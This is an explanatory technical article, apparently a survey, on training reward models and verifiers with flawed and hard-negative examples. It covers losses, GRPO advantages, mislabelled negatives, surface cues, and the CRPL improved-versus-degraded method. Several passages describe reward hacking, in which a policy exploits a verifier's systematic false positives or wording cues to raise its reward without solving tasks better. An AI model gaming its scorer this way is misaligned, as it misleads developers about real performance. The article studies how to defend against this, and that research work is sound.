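# Training reward and verifier models with negative and flawed examples

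## Reward models, verifiers and why they are trained on wrong answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, usually a large language model. Developers train one when they want a language model to improve at a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and need to score its attempts automatically. During reinforcement learning, the language model produces many attempts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A verifier only decides whether a response is correct. It can be a trained model, a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or a set of tests for a program.

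A trained scorer learns from labelled examples, which need to include wrong answers as well as right ones. If every response in the training data were right, a model that always output "right" would fit the data perfectly and be useless. Developers therefore collect wrong answers, and in much recent work they generate them deliberately. Most wrong answers are easy to spot, and a scorer trained only on those can still accept wrong answers that look correct.

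### One problem and two solutions

A grade-school problem from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduces the vocabulary. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but Tim gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save?

The two services in the bundle cost $10 each, so the bundle costs $20 less 20%, or $16. Netflix brings the total to $26, so Tim saves $34. The wrong solution printed in the paper calculates the price of the whole bundle as 80% of $10, which gives a total of $18 and a saving of $42. This solution reads well, and its only error is ignoring the word "each".

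The policy is the language model being trained, which writes such solutions. Each complete solution sampled from it is a rollout. Sampling is random, so four rollouts for Tim's problem may end in different answers. A reward model takes the problem and a rollout and returns a score. It might give 2.1 to the $34 solution and 1.3 to the $42 one. A verifier returns a verdict, and here it could simply compare the last number in the rollout with 34.

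The $42 solution becomes a negative example once somebody labels it as wrong and adds it to a reward model's training data. The $42 and $34 solutions, with a label marking the better one, form a preference pair. The $42 solution is also a hard negative, at least for the conventional reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested, because that model scored it 0.999 on a scale where 1 means certainly correct.

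### Kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in what they output. A discriminative reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer on top that turns its internal state into one number. A generative verifier has no added layer and gives its verdict in text, often after written reasoning. *RRC* (2026) still sorts mainstream reward models into these two types. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list several complaints against the discriminative type, including that the score comes with no explanation and that training the added layer can distort what the underlying model learned earlier. Generative verifiers can spend more computation on difficult cases, but some accept wrong answers because of a stock phrase.

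They also differ in what they evaluate. An outcome score depends on the final answer, so $42 gets nothing and $34 gets full marks. A process score evaluates the reasoning, usually step by step. In the $42 solution, the price of Netflix is correct, the $8 bundle is the mistake, and the later arithmetic is correct but carries the mistake forward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to collect and scale but unable to locate the faulty step, and process rewards as denser, harder to collect, and easier to exploit if badly specified.

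An outcome check can also pass a rollout with faulty reasoning. Suppose one prices the bundle at $8, then adds that $8 twice for no stated reason. It gets $26 and a saving of $34, which is the correct answer.

The term "outcome reward model" causes some confusion because many of these models produce a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). "Outcome" refers to the label used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers train each score to predict whether the final answer is correct, so the labels don't show where an error occurred.

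The remaining difference is whether the scorer is given the answer key. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes a reference-free scorer as R(q, r), a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based one as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground-truth answer. A reference-based scorer can check Tim's problem by comparing $42 with $34, while a reference-free one has to find the missing "each".

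Checking a response against an answer key is not trivial. Yan and colleagues ran *math-verify*, a widely used rule-based checker, on a test set in which half the responses were correct. It was right 85.6% of the time on numerical answers but only 51.6% on free-form text, barely better than guessing. Language models prompted to do the comparison did much better on the same set, and several scored above 95%. Both methods need an answer key, though, and none exists for much of what people want from language models.

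### The two training losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Reward models mostly use one of two losses, depending on whether each label applies to a single response or a pair.

For single responses the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. Let p be the model's estimated probability that a response is correct, and let y be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. With natural logarithms throughout,

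`loss = −[ y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]`

For a wrong response, only the second term is nonzero. The $42 solution, scored at 0.999, has a loss of −log(0.001), about 6.9. If the model had scored it at 0.01, the loss would have been about 0.01.

For pairs the standard choice comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one response being preferred to another depends on the gap between their scores, passed through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choosing the scores that make the observed preferences most likely gives

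`loss = −log sigmoid(s_better − s_worse)`

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2.1 from a model trained with this loss therefore does not mean "probably correct", as a score of 0.9 from a model trained with cross-entropy would. But the pairwise loss does not require solutions to be labeled correct or incorrect, so it can use two correct solutions of which one is clearer, or two wrong ones of which one went wrong later.

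The gap also determines how much the model learns from a pair. Suppose a third rollout for Tim's problem adds $60 and $10, answers $70, and gets a score of −3.9 from the reward model. The table lists this rollout, the $42 solution, and two cases in which the model does worse. The last column gives the size of the loss's slope with respect to the margin, which determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

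| Pair | Margin (better − worse) | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 against $70 | 6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| $34 against $42 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Equal scores | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Wrong solution ahead by 2 | −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The $70 pair takes as much computation as the $42 pair but gives a training signal about 125 times weaker. A dataset full of pairs like the $70 one will produce low loss and high accuracy, but it will hardly change the model after the early stages of training.

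The push equals 1 − sigmoid(margin). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining, because the loss concentrates on difficult pairs without anyone selecting them. *APLOT* (2025), a method for training reward models, adds a target margin to the loss and finds the same pattern, with a strong signal for hard pairs that almost disappears for easy ones. Binary cross-entropy behaves similarly. For a wrong response, the push on the underlying score equals p, the predicted probability that the response is correct, so a response already scored at 0.002 contributes almost nothing.

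The loss can give hard pairs more weight only if the dataset contains some. It also cannot distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one, so correct labels matter more when training uses hard negatives. If an annotator marks the $42 solution as the better of the two, a good reward model will score the other solution higher. The margin will then be negative, and the mislabelled pair will have one of the largest effects on the update of any pair in the batch.

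### From a score to a change in the policy

Many current systems turn rewards into updates with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does away with it by sampling a group of responses to the same problem and using their average as the yardstick. Each response gets an advantage:

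`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four rollouts for Tim's problem end in the answers $34, $42, $70 and $70, and an accurate verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

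Subtracting the mean suits Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. Dividing by the standard deviation is less clearly helpful. If a reward model gives four responses nearly identical scores, the division scales the small differences between them, some of which may be noise, up to the size of large ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that one later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and another, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same.

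If the verifier misses the ignored "each", the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update then raises the probability of the $42 solution as much as that of the $34 one, and the correct solution's advantage drops from 1.73 to 1. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Accepting the $42 solution is a false positive. Rejecting a right response is a false negative, as when a checker compares text and treats "0.5" as different from "1/2". The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of these rates, including one on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker there rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while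 a language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other checkers make the two errors in different proportions. What counts as an error also depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is sound reasoning, accepting the rollout that reached $34 by adding $8 twice is also a false positive, even though its answer matches the key.

An occasional random false positive does limited damage because it gives the policy no pattern to learn. Systematic false positives do more. If the verifier regularly accepts solutions that misread words, those solutions keep earning rewards and the updates make them more common. The average reward then rises while the share of correct answers stalls or falls. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors without doing the task better. Repeated updates toward higher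 reward can produce it without any intention on the policy's part. The main reason to train a reward model on hard negatives is that reinforcement learning would otherwise multiply the wrong responses that the model scores too highly.

### Wrong answers can also train the policy

In the example above, the rejected rollouts had negative advantages, so wrong answers were already changing the policy directly. This is easy to confuse with training a scorer, but several researchers have studied it separately. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) trained policies to avoid bad choices at critical steps of a solution, and gained about as much as from eight times more correct synthetic data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lowered the probability of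 wrong answers without reinforcing any right ones, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

Both results concern what a policy learns from its own failures once a checker has identified them, whereas training a reward model on wrong answers changes the checker itself. A project can do either without the other, and success at one is no evidence of whether the other will work.

### How the practice began

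An early and influential version came from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and used it to train verifiers in three steps. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems for two passes, sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it, and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second model then learned to predict those labels. (Their loss was mean squared error; switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

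"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" used its verifier to select solutions, not for reinforcement learning. For each test problem, the model generated 100 solutions and the verifier selected the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large generator worked much better than the reverse, and they suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues. They also found that results improved only up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem, then declined as the search began to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Sampling enough solutions was sufficient to find the verifier's errors, even without training a policy against it.

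*Generative Verifiers* then treated the task as ordinary text prediction. Zhang and colleagues showed a language model a problem and a solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and trained it to produce "Yes" for right solutions and "No" for wrong ones. The score was the probability of "Yes". A second version wrote a step-by-step check before answering, and averaged its score over 32 such checks. It gave the $42 solution to Tim's problem a score of 0.0015.

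That example was chosen to show the difference, and the average gain was smaller. Zhang and colleagues also took verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and tested them on college mathematics. The generator alone solved 47.6% of the problems. Picking the best of 32 solutions raised this to 53.0% with a discriminative verifier and 56.1% with the step-by-step generative one. The generative version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing anything first did about as well as discriminative verifiers or slightly better, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the written check.

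*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions later work on automatic labels for single steps, verifiers such as CompassVerifier that check answers across many subjects, and RL Tango, which trains a generator and a generative verifier together. The two early studies used whatever wrong solutions the generator happened to produce. A generator that solves a problem 95 times in 100 leaves about five wrong solutions for the verifier's training set, and all of them may be as obviously wrong as $70.

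## Collecting, writing and labelling the flawed examples

When the policy's own wrong solutions are too few or too obvious, developers can sample more of them or make negatives themselves. They can make negatives by editing correct solutions, rewriting reasoning to make it worse in a specified way, or using fragments with no content. These options differ in cost, in how reliable the labels are, and in how closely the examples resemble the errors that will appear when the scorer is used.

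### One problem, four kinds of negative

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) includes a short shopping problem. John buys 4 notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off the total, and pays with a $20 bill. The notebooks cost $12 and the discount is $1.20, so he pays $10.80 and gets $9.20 in change.

| Source | Negative for this problem | Extra cost | Label | Likeness to the policy's errors |
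|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled rollout | Reaches $10.80, then subtracts $12 from $20 and answers $8 | None during reinforcement learning | As good as the answer check | Exact, until the policy changes |
| Edited solution | Takes 10% of $12 to be $0.12 and answers $8.12 | One call to an editing model, plus a check | Sure only after the check | Depends on the errors the editor is told to make |
| Degraded reasoning | Skips the discount step but still answers $9.20 | One call to a rewriting model | Says only "worse than the original" | Depends on the dimensions chosen |
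| Empty fragment | "Let's solve this step by step." | Almost none | Nearly certain | None to ordinary errors |

Sampling takes little extra work because reinforcement learning already produces the rollouts. In other fields, a failure must be checked more closely before it counts as a negative. *OSReward* (2026), which trains a reward model for agents that operate a computer, deliberately collects extra failed runs, then uses an agreement filter and several judges to remove those that failed because of the test environment.

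An edit gives the location and type of the error, which are needed to train a process reward model and which a sampled rollout doesn't supply. The editor has to recompute the later steps, because a scorer could otherwise find the error by looking for numbers that don't match, such as the $0.12 discount followed by the old total of $10.80.

Degraded reasoning suits the pairwise loss because the label is a comparison. Lu and colleagues built a checker that covers six ways reasoning can be worse: drift from the question, missing or redundant steps, steps out of order, contradictions, wrong formulas or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer. If the degraded version still ends in the correct answer, $9.20, an answer check can't confirm the label. Some methods train a reward model entirely on the contrast between improved and degraded reasoning.

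Empty fragments are worth including as negatives, because Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A truncated solution is a less certain negative. If it stops after "$12 − $1.20 = $10.80", every line is right, and a "wrong" label would mean only that it is unfinished.

*OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains a critic of computer-use actions, directly compares two sources of negative examples. It pairs 50,000 correct actions with either 50,000 constructed wrong actions or 50,000 actions that a GPT model had marked as wrong. The critic trained on constructed negatives did clearly better, while the other did worse than the baseline. The paper attributes the worse result to noisy labels, which suggests that natural errors are of little use when many of them are actually correct actions.

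### When the label is wrong

Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers, which can then enter the training set as negatives. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of over 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They kept the 226,000 responses that had a properly formatted answer but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models then compared each response with the reference answer. Both models marked 87,000 of the responses (38.5%) as correct. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

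The share of rejections that are mistaken differs from the false negative rate, and it rises as the policy improves. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and every wrong one, and the policy is right half the time, 1,000 rollouts produce 550 rejections, of which 50 (9%) are correct answers. If the policy is right 95% of the time, there are 145 rejections, of which 95 (66%) are correct answers. So when wrong rollouts are scarce, most of the rollouts labelled wrong may be right.

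The training loss makes this worse. Suppose a fairly good reward model gives right responses a probability of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05, and is then trained on the whole rejected set as negatives. The gradient of binary cross-entropy on each negative is proportional to that probability, so the mislabelled 38.5% would contribute about twelve times as much total gradient as all the genuine negatives together.

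Requiring two labellers to agree removes many of these cases. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the responses that both models had called correct and found one mistake, though with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be close to 3%. The count of 87,000 leaves out every correct response that either model missed, so 38.5% may be too low.

To build a set of negatives, a developer would keep only the responses that both labellers reject. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the responses that verifiers disagreed about were mostly wrong, so dropping disputed cases discards some good hard negatives. Labellers also share mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

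Xu and colleagues also trained a small model, TinyV, to re-examine rejected answers during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi put the benefit at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step. They point out that nobody has reported TinyV's false positive rate. A developer who used TinyV to clean a set of negatives would want to know that rate, because the set would lose every wrong response that TinyV accepted.

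Edited solutions have the opposite problem, because the edit may not change the final answer. Suppose the editor misreads "10% off the total" as 10% off each notebook. The discount is then four times $0.30, which is still $1.20, and the change is still $9.20. Running the answer check again after the edit catches this. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* how much requiring a wrong answer can matter. They trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions and used these to train a policy, which averaged 34.53 on five mathematics benchmarks. When they dropped the requirement that the generated answers be wrong, the average fell to 26.99, well below the 33.28 that the policy had scored before this training.

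Rerunning the answer check can't show whether an edit has spoiled a step if the answer stays the same. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, work with formal logic, which allows a stronger test. For most error types, they use a prover to test whether the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, and discard the example if it does. For structural errors, such as circular reasoning, they check the order and direction of the steps instead.

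The answer check also passes right answers reached by bad reasoning, like the solution to Tim's problem that added $8 twice. Catching these requires a labeller that reads the steps. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trained a process reward model for subjects from law to physics, used a language model as the labeller. The model was given the question, the right answer and a reference explanation, and asked to find the first bad step in each solution. The labeller found one in 47,163 of 84,098 solutions. Its instructions also counted a step as bad if it was hard to verify, so some of those steps may be correct.

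People have to review a sample to measure such a labeller's accuracy, but their labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human step annotations, are wrong.

### How hard the negatives should be

Two recent studies compare hard negatives with ordinary ones. Both use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same pairwise loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, but it computes the score of a response y from the policy itself:

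`s(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )`

Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and β is a constant. Training lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the better one.

Lu and colleagues selected hard negatives from about 600,000 existing solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored the solutions with their six-dimensional checker and removed those that were broken, trivially right or hopelessly wrong, which left 280,000. They used these to build about 10,000 preference pairs in which the rejected solution had a weighted error score between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in structure or logic. The $8 solution to the notebook problem scores 0.37, of which 0.25 comes from its wrong answer and 0.08 from the contradiction between $10.80 and $12. The checker takes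 about 0.6 seconds per solution on an ordinary processor, or roughly 100 hours for all 600,000.

For comparison, they trained the same models on random pairs labelled by final answer alone. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Starting model (1.5B parameters) | GSM8K before | Random pairs | Hard negatives | MATH before | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
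|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned on mathematics | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

Hard negatives did better in every comparison, and random pairs made all three models slightly worse on MATH. It's less clear that hardness was the reason, because the filter also removed mislabelled pairs. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop on MATH to correct answers reached by bad reasoning and to wrong answers caused by one slip in otherwise sound reasoning. They also gave the selected pairs unequal weights in the loss, while weighting the random pairs equally. The experiment can't separate the effects of hardness, removing mislabelled pairs and weighting.

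Di and colleagues trained a model to generate their negatives. They first trained a reward model to prefer correct solutions, then used GRPO to train the generator, giving the highest reward to well-formatted solutions that had a wrong answer but still scored well with the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a generated wrong solution at 3.34, the correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary sampled failure at −3.13. They then ran DPO on three policies that had already been through reinforcement learning, using each policy's own correct responses as the preferred response in every pair.

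Plausible negatives raised the three policies' average scores on seven benchmarks by 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points, while ordinary sampled negatives lowered them by 0.65, 4.40 and 0.59. (The averages printed in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight. The abstract's average improvement of 2.03% doesn't follow from either version.) The gains are small and uneven. The policy built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest of the three, improved from 11.00 to 14.67 on the 2024 AIME, or about one more of the 30 problems solved, but scored lower on three of the other benchmarks. The harm from ordinary negatives is more striking, although most of it occurred in one policy.

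The generated solutions also contained different errors from the sampled failures. A language model classified most errors in the generated solutions as wrong facts, theorems or definitions, and most of those in the sampled failures as faulty reasoning or false premises. A scorer trained only on the generated solutions would have few examples of the mistakes the policy makes most often.

A third experiment is closer to reward modelling because it scores answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of a language model on right answers to grade-school science questions and another on wrong answers. An answer's score was its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second. On multiple-choice test questions, the untrained model got 60% right, the copy trained on right answers got 66%, and the two copies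 combined got 81%. Wrong options from the same question worked best as negatives. Answers from other science questions helped less, and even unrelated text brought accuracy to 70%. The wrong options in training and test come from the same exam, so the model may partly have learned how exam writers phrase a wrong option.

The argument about the loss also applies to reward models, because they use the same formula as DPO and also learn little from pairs they already separate widely. But the same pairs aren't necessarily hard for both, since difficulty depends on the policy's probabilities under DPO and on the reward model's own scores in reward modelling. The solutions from Di and colleagues' generator are a partial exception, because their reward model had already scored them highly, so they are hard negatives for that model. However, Di and colleagues used them to train policies. Neither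 DPO study measured whether training on hard negatives makes a reward model more accurate, and the benchmark gains don't show whether it does.

### Choosing the kinds of error

Anyone who edits errors into solutions has to decide which types to use, and the number varies between papers. Pan and colleagues describe FG-PRM, a process reward model from 2024 trained to detect six types of error, including fabrication, miscalculation and contradiction of the context. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses only two, mathematical and consistency errors, but its model has to identify the type before it scores the step. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set for medical reasoning, has 14, including reversing cause and effect. Not every type makes sense for every question, so the method picks one to three that fit, and it also combines errors within one solution.

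Chi and Wang use 11 types of error in 20,000 pairs. About 54% of the errors confuse logical connectives, such as reading "either A or B but not both" as "A or B". A further 21% concern the structure of the argument, such as using a fact before establishing it. Using a scorer trained on these pairs to pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems raised average accuracy from 0.528 to 0.591 with one base model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with another. Chi and Wang also report that the scorer beat a simple majority vote with both models, but for the first model the seven task scores they print for the vote average 0.609, higher than the scorer's 0.591. On mathematics, which the training data did not cover, the scorer's F1 for finding errors (a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still poor.

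VersaPRM tried the same idea on a larger scale. A language model rewrote 73,829 correct steps to contain errors, each time choosing between two error types drawn from a list of five. Adding these steps to the sampled errors improved results in subjects far from mathematics when the reward model's scores weighted a vote among solutions, but the paper found no general benefit.

A list that covers the policy's real errors may still not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) injected errors into multiplication problems and confirmed that these included nearly all the mistakes the model made on its own. Training on them still failed to teach the model to correct itself. Fixing errors is harder than recognising them, so this result is a reason for caution with reward models but doesn't show that they would fail too.

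### Surface cues

If the policy wrote every correct solution in a training set and a different model wrote every incorrect one, a scorer can reach high accuracy by recognising the second model's style. That difference in style disappears in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes every solution, and the scorer may have learned little about errors. Differences in length or layout can reveal the label just as well.

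The most direct test comes from document search. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to score how relevant a document is to a query. Some of the irrelevant documents came from the existing collection, and a language model wrote the others to look relevant. The table shows ranking quality (0 to 100) on four benchmarks.

| Irrelevant documents used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
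|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the collection | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Written by a language model | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with targeted edits and a training penalty | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Training on machine-written negatives alone ruined the scorer. When they were mixed with other negatives, the machine-written documents were harder at first, but the model soon learned to recognise them, and their weight in the loss fell more than a thousandfold. They still shifted the model's parameters, in a direction that had less and less to do with relevance. Two changes together made the machine-written negatives improve performance instead of harming it. The language model was told to break one specific requirement of the query at a time, and an added training term kept the scores of machine-written documents from clustering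 apart from the rest. Some of the original machine-written documents were also vague or off topic, so style doesn't fully explain the failure.

Nobody has run the same test on reward models for reasoning, but there are signs of the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished. Much of the gain had therefore come from wording, although that doesn't prove that the reward model's negatives caused the problem. *CoRe* (2026) describes a similar problem with video, where a reward model trained to prefer real clips to generated ones learns to detect "realness" instead of quality. Its remedy is to add real clips that people would rate as poor, so that good and bad examples share a source.

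For reasoning, the equivalent is to take right and wrong solutions from the same policy, or to pass both through the same rewriter. The VersaPRM prompt asks for an error in the same tone and style as the surrounding steps, which depends on the editing model following that instruction. Chi and Wang go further and translate both versions of a logical argument into English with the same background story, names and phrasing, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning.

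Developers can also test a finished dataset for cues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how many words the better and worse responses share, trains two simple classifiers to tell them apart by style alone, and paraphrases the responses to see whether reward models still prefer the same ones. Neither classifier exceeded 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the responses may still differ somewhat in style. The paraphrase test better shows whether a reward model relies on those differences.

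## Training a reward model to tell improved reasoning from degraded reasoning

Contrastive Reasoning-Process Reward Learning (CRPL) has a language model rewrite the same piece of reasoning twice, once to improve it and once to damage it. A reward model then learns to score the improved version higher. Fan, Zhang and colleagues published the method in *Posterior-GRPO* (August 2025) as "Optimized-Degraded" training and renamed it in a 2026 revision called *ReCode*. They designed it for programming, where the policy writes a plan before the code. Tests can check the code but not whether the plan was sound.

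Fan and colleagues first tested whether sound plans were associated with correct code. They sampled 50 solutions per problem, had GPT-4o-mini classify each plan as sound or flawed, and found a very strong association (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴). However, they excluded every solution whose code departed from its plan. Among the rest, a flawed plan would usually produce faulty code, so the test reveals little about how often the plan determines the outcome in practice.

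### One problem, three plans

The training data starts from about 24,000 coding problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, writes a plan without any code for each problem. The same model then receives each problem and its plan under two separate prompts, one to improve the plan and one to degrade it.

Both prompts cover three dimensions: factual accuracy (errors such as a misstated constraint or a wrong running time), logical rigour (missing steps, irrelevant steps and arguments that stop early) and logical coherence (whether each step leads to the next). The model picks one or more of these to improve or degrade, and the degrading prompt's instruction is to make flaws "as subtle as realistically possible". The model explains its changes in a separate section, so the plan itself contains no comment on its flaws.

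In this invented example, a program is given a list of a share's daily prices. It must return the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one, or 0 if no such trade makes money.

| Version | Plan |
|---|---|
| Original | Go through the list once, remembering the lowest price so far. Each day, subtract it from the current price, and keep the largest difference. For 5, 2, 6, 1, 4 the answer is 6 − 2 = 4. |
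| Improved | The purchase must come first, so only the lowest earlier price matters. Set the lowest price to the first price and the best profit to 0. For each later price, subtract the lowest price, update the best profit, then update the lowest price. For 5, 2, 6, 1, 4 the differences are −3, 4, −1 and 3, so the answer is 4. If prices only fall, the best profit stays at 0. |
| Degraded | Go through the list once, recording the lowest and highest prices. Buying at the lowest and selling at the highest gives the largest profit. For 5, 2, 6, 1, 4 the answer is 6 − 1 = 5. |

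The degraded plan drops the rule that the purchase comes first, and in this list the 6 comes before the 1. Its arithmetic is correct and it reads as well as the original, but a program that followed it would fail the tests.

The original plan is harder to classify because it doesn't give a starting value for the largest difference. Code that starts at 0 will pass every test, but code that starts with the first difference will return a negative number when prices only fall. Tests therefore can't reliably show that the improved plan is better than the original, and CRPL takes its labels from the instructions given to the rewriting model.

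That makes the labels easy to produce but doesn't verify them. The prompts call the original plan "golden", although the model wrote it without running any code. If the original method is wrong, the "improved" version may explain the same wrong method more clearly. The label would still be defensible as a comparison, but the reward model would learn to prefer clarity where correctness matters more.

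### Three kinds of pair

Each problem gives three preference pairs: improved over degraded, improved over original, and original over degraded. Fan and colleagues used these pairs, at most about 72,000 in total, to train reward models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose that partway through training, the model scores the improved, original and degraded share-price plans at 1.2, 0.5 and −0.6.

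| Pair | Margin | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved over degraded | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Improved over original | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Original over degraded | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Across the three pairs, training pushes the improved plan's score up by 0.47 and the degraded plan's down by 0.39. The original plan is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so the upward and downward pushes on its score nearly cancel.

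Once the model ranks the three plans correctly, improved-over-degraded comparisons have the widest margin and change the model least. They were still the most useful single type when Fan and colleagues trained models on one type at a time, and in the 2025 version they beat the other single types by 18.5% on average. Using all three types together worked better still. Fan and colleagues suggest that a larger contrast in quality gives a clearer training signal.

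Label noise is one reason this could be true. If the rewriting model fails to improve a plan, the improved-over-original label may be wrong, but the improved-over-degraded label will usually still be correct because the degraded plan was deliberately made worse.

Traces of rewriting could also explain the results, independently of the size of the contrast. The rewritten plan is always preferred in improved-over-original pairs and always rejected in original-over-degraded pairs, so a reward model trained on either type alone could do well by detecting those traces. This doesn't work for improved-over-degraded pairs, because the same model has rewritten both plans, and it mostly stops working when the three types are mixed. The ablation can't separate these explanations. A useful control would replace the original plan with a paraphrase of the same quality, written by the rewriting model.

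Even pairs of improved and degraded reasoning may contain cues to the label. One prompt can ask for extra steps and the other for an argument that stops early, so length may still reveal some labels.

### Building LCB-RB

A scorer that detects flaws introduced on purpose may still miss those a policy produces on its own. To test this, Fan and colleagues built LCB-RB from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote 50 solutions to each of 880 problems, each consisting of a plan and a program. Tests showed which programs were correct.

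Test results alone don't give reliable labels for plans, since a good plan can end in a program that fails because of a missing import. Fan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether each plan had a flaw and whether its program followed it, and they dropped solutions where the program didn't follow the plan. In each pair, the better example is a sound plan whose program passed the tests, and the worse one is a flawed plan whose program failed. Sound plans were more common, so they matched each flawed plan with one randomly chosen sound plan for the same problem.

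The first version of LCB-RB had 187 pairs. The 2026 version has 219, and two people checked the examples after the model filtered them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.769, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two labels were equally common, this would mean they agreed about 88% of the time.

This test is stricter than one on held-out training pairs would be. One model wrote both members of each pair for the same problem, and nobody edited them to make them better or worse. The reward model also gets less information than GPT-4o did, because it judges the plan without the program.

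### How well the trained model does

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each scorer ranks correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. The LCB-RB results are from the 2026 revision. The other two columns are from the 2025 version and use *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test set for reward models.

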